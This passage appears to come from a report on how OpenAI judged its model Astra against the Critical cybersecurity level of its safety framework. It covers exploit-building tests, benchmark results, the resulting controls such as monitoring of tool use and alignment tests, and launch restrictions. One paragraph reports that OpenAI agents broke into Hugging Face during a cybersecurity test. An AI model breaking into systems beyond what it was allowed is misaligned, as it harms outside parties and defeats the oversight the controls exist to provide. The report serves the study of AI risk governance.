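The decision began with cybersecurity, where OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. A model reaches the Critical level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

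In a lab test, OpenAI gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told its experts not to offer any ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a version of the browser that lacked some normal protections. It adapted the attack to the official version in another 12 hours. It also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. Irregular, a security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

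These tests require programming skill, including the ability to navigate a large codebase. But a resolve rate shows only that a model can repair known bugs, and OpenAI needed to know whether a model could find unknown bugs and exploit them.

The other reason was that, as METR reported in August 2026, OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test in July. OpenAI says it then introduced strict controls on training and testing, and added more when it realised that Astra might reach Critical. It encrypted the model's stored copies, monitored all its tool use, and required it to pass alignment tests before staff could use it. It also paused any internal work with the model that didn't meet the new rules until it complied.

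The launch restrictions reflected the same concerns. According to Axios, in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations got access first. Paying ChatGPT users and software developers were to follow within days, but only a small group of trusted testers would have the strongest cyber capabilities. OpenAI's safeguards distinguish between attacking systems and repairing them. In OpenAI's tests of Daybreak Blue, a programme for people who defend computer systems, Astra completed every task that involved finding, analysing and patching flaws. In a separate test of advanced cyber work, it fully completed only 3.5% of the requests.

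Version 2 of the framework called for OpenAI to halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards, and the same rule applies to self-improvement. OpenAI also said in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Constantin reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, but the following month OpenAI applied a definition of Critical cyber capability to Astra that matched the April 2025 one almost word for word.
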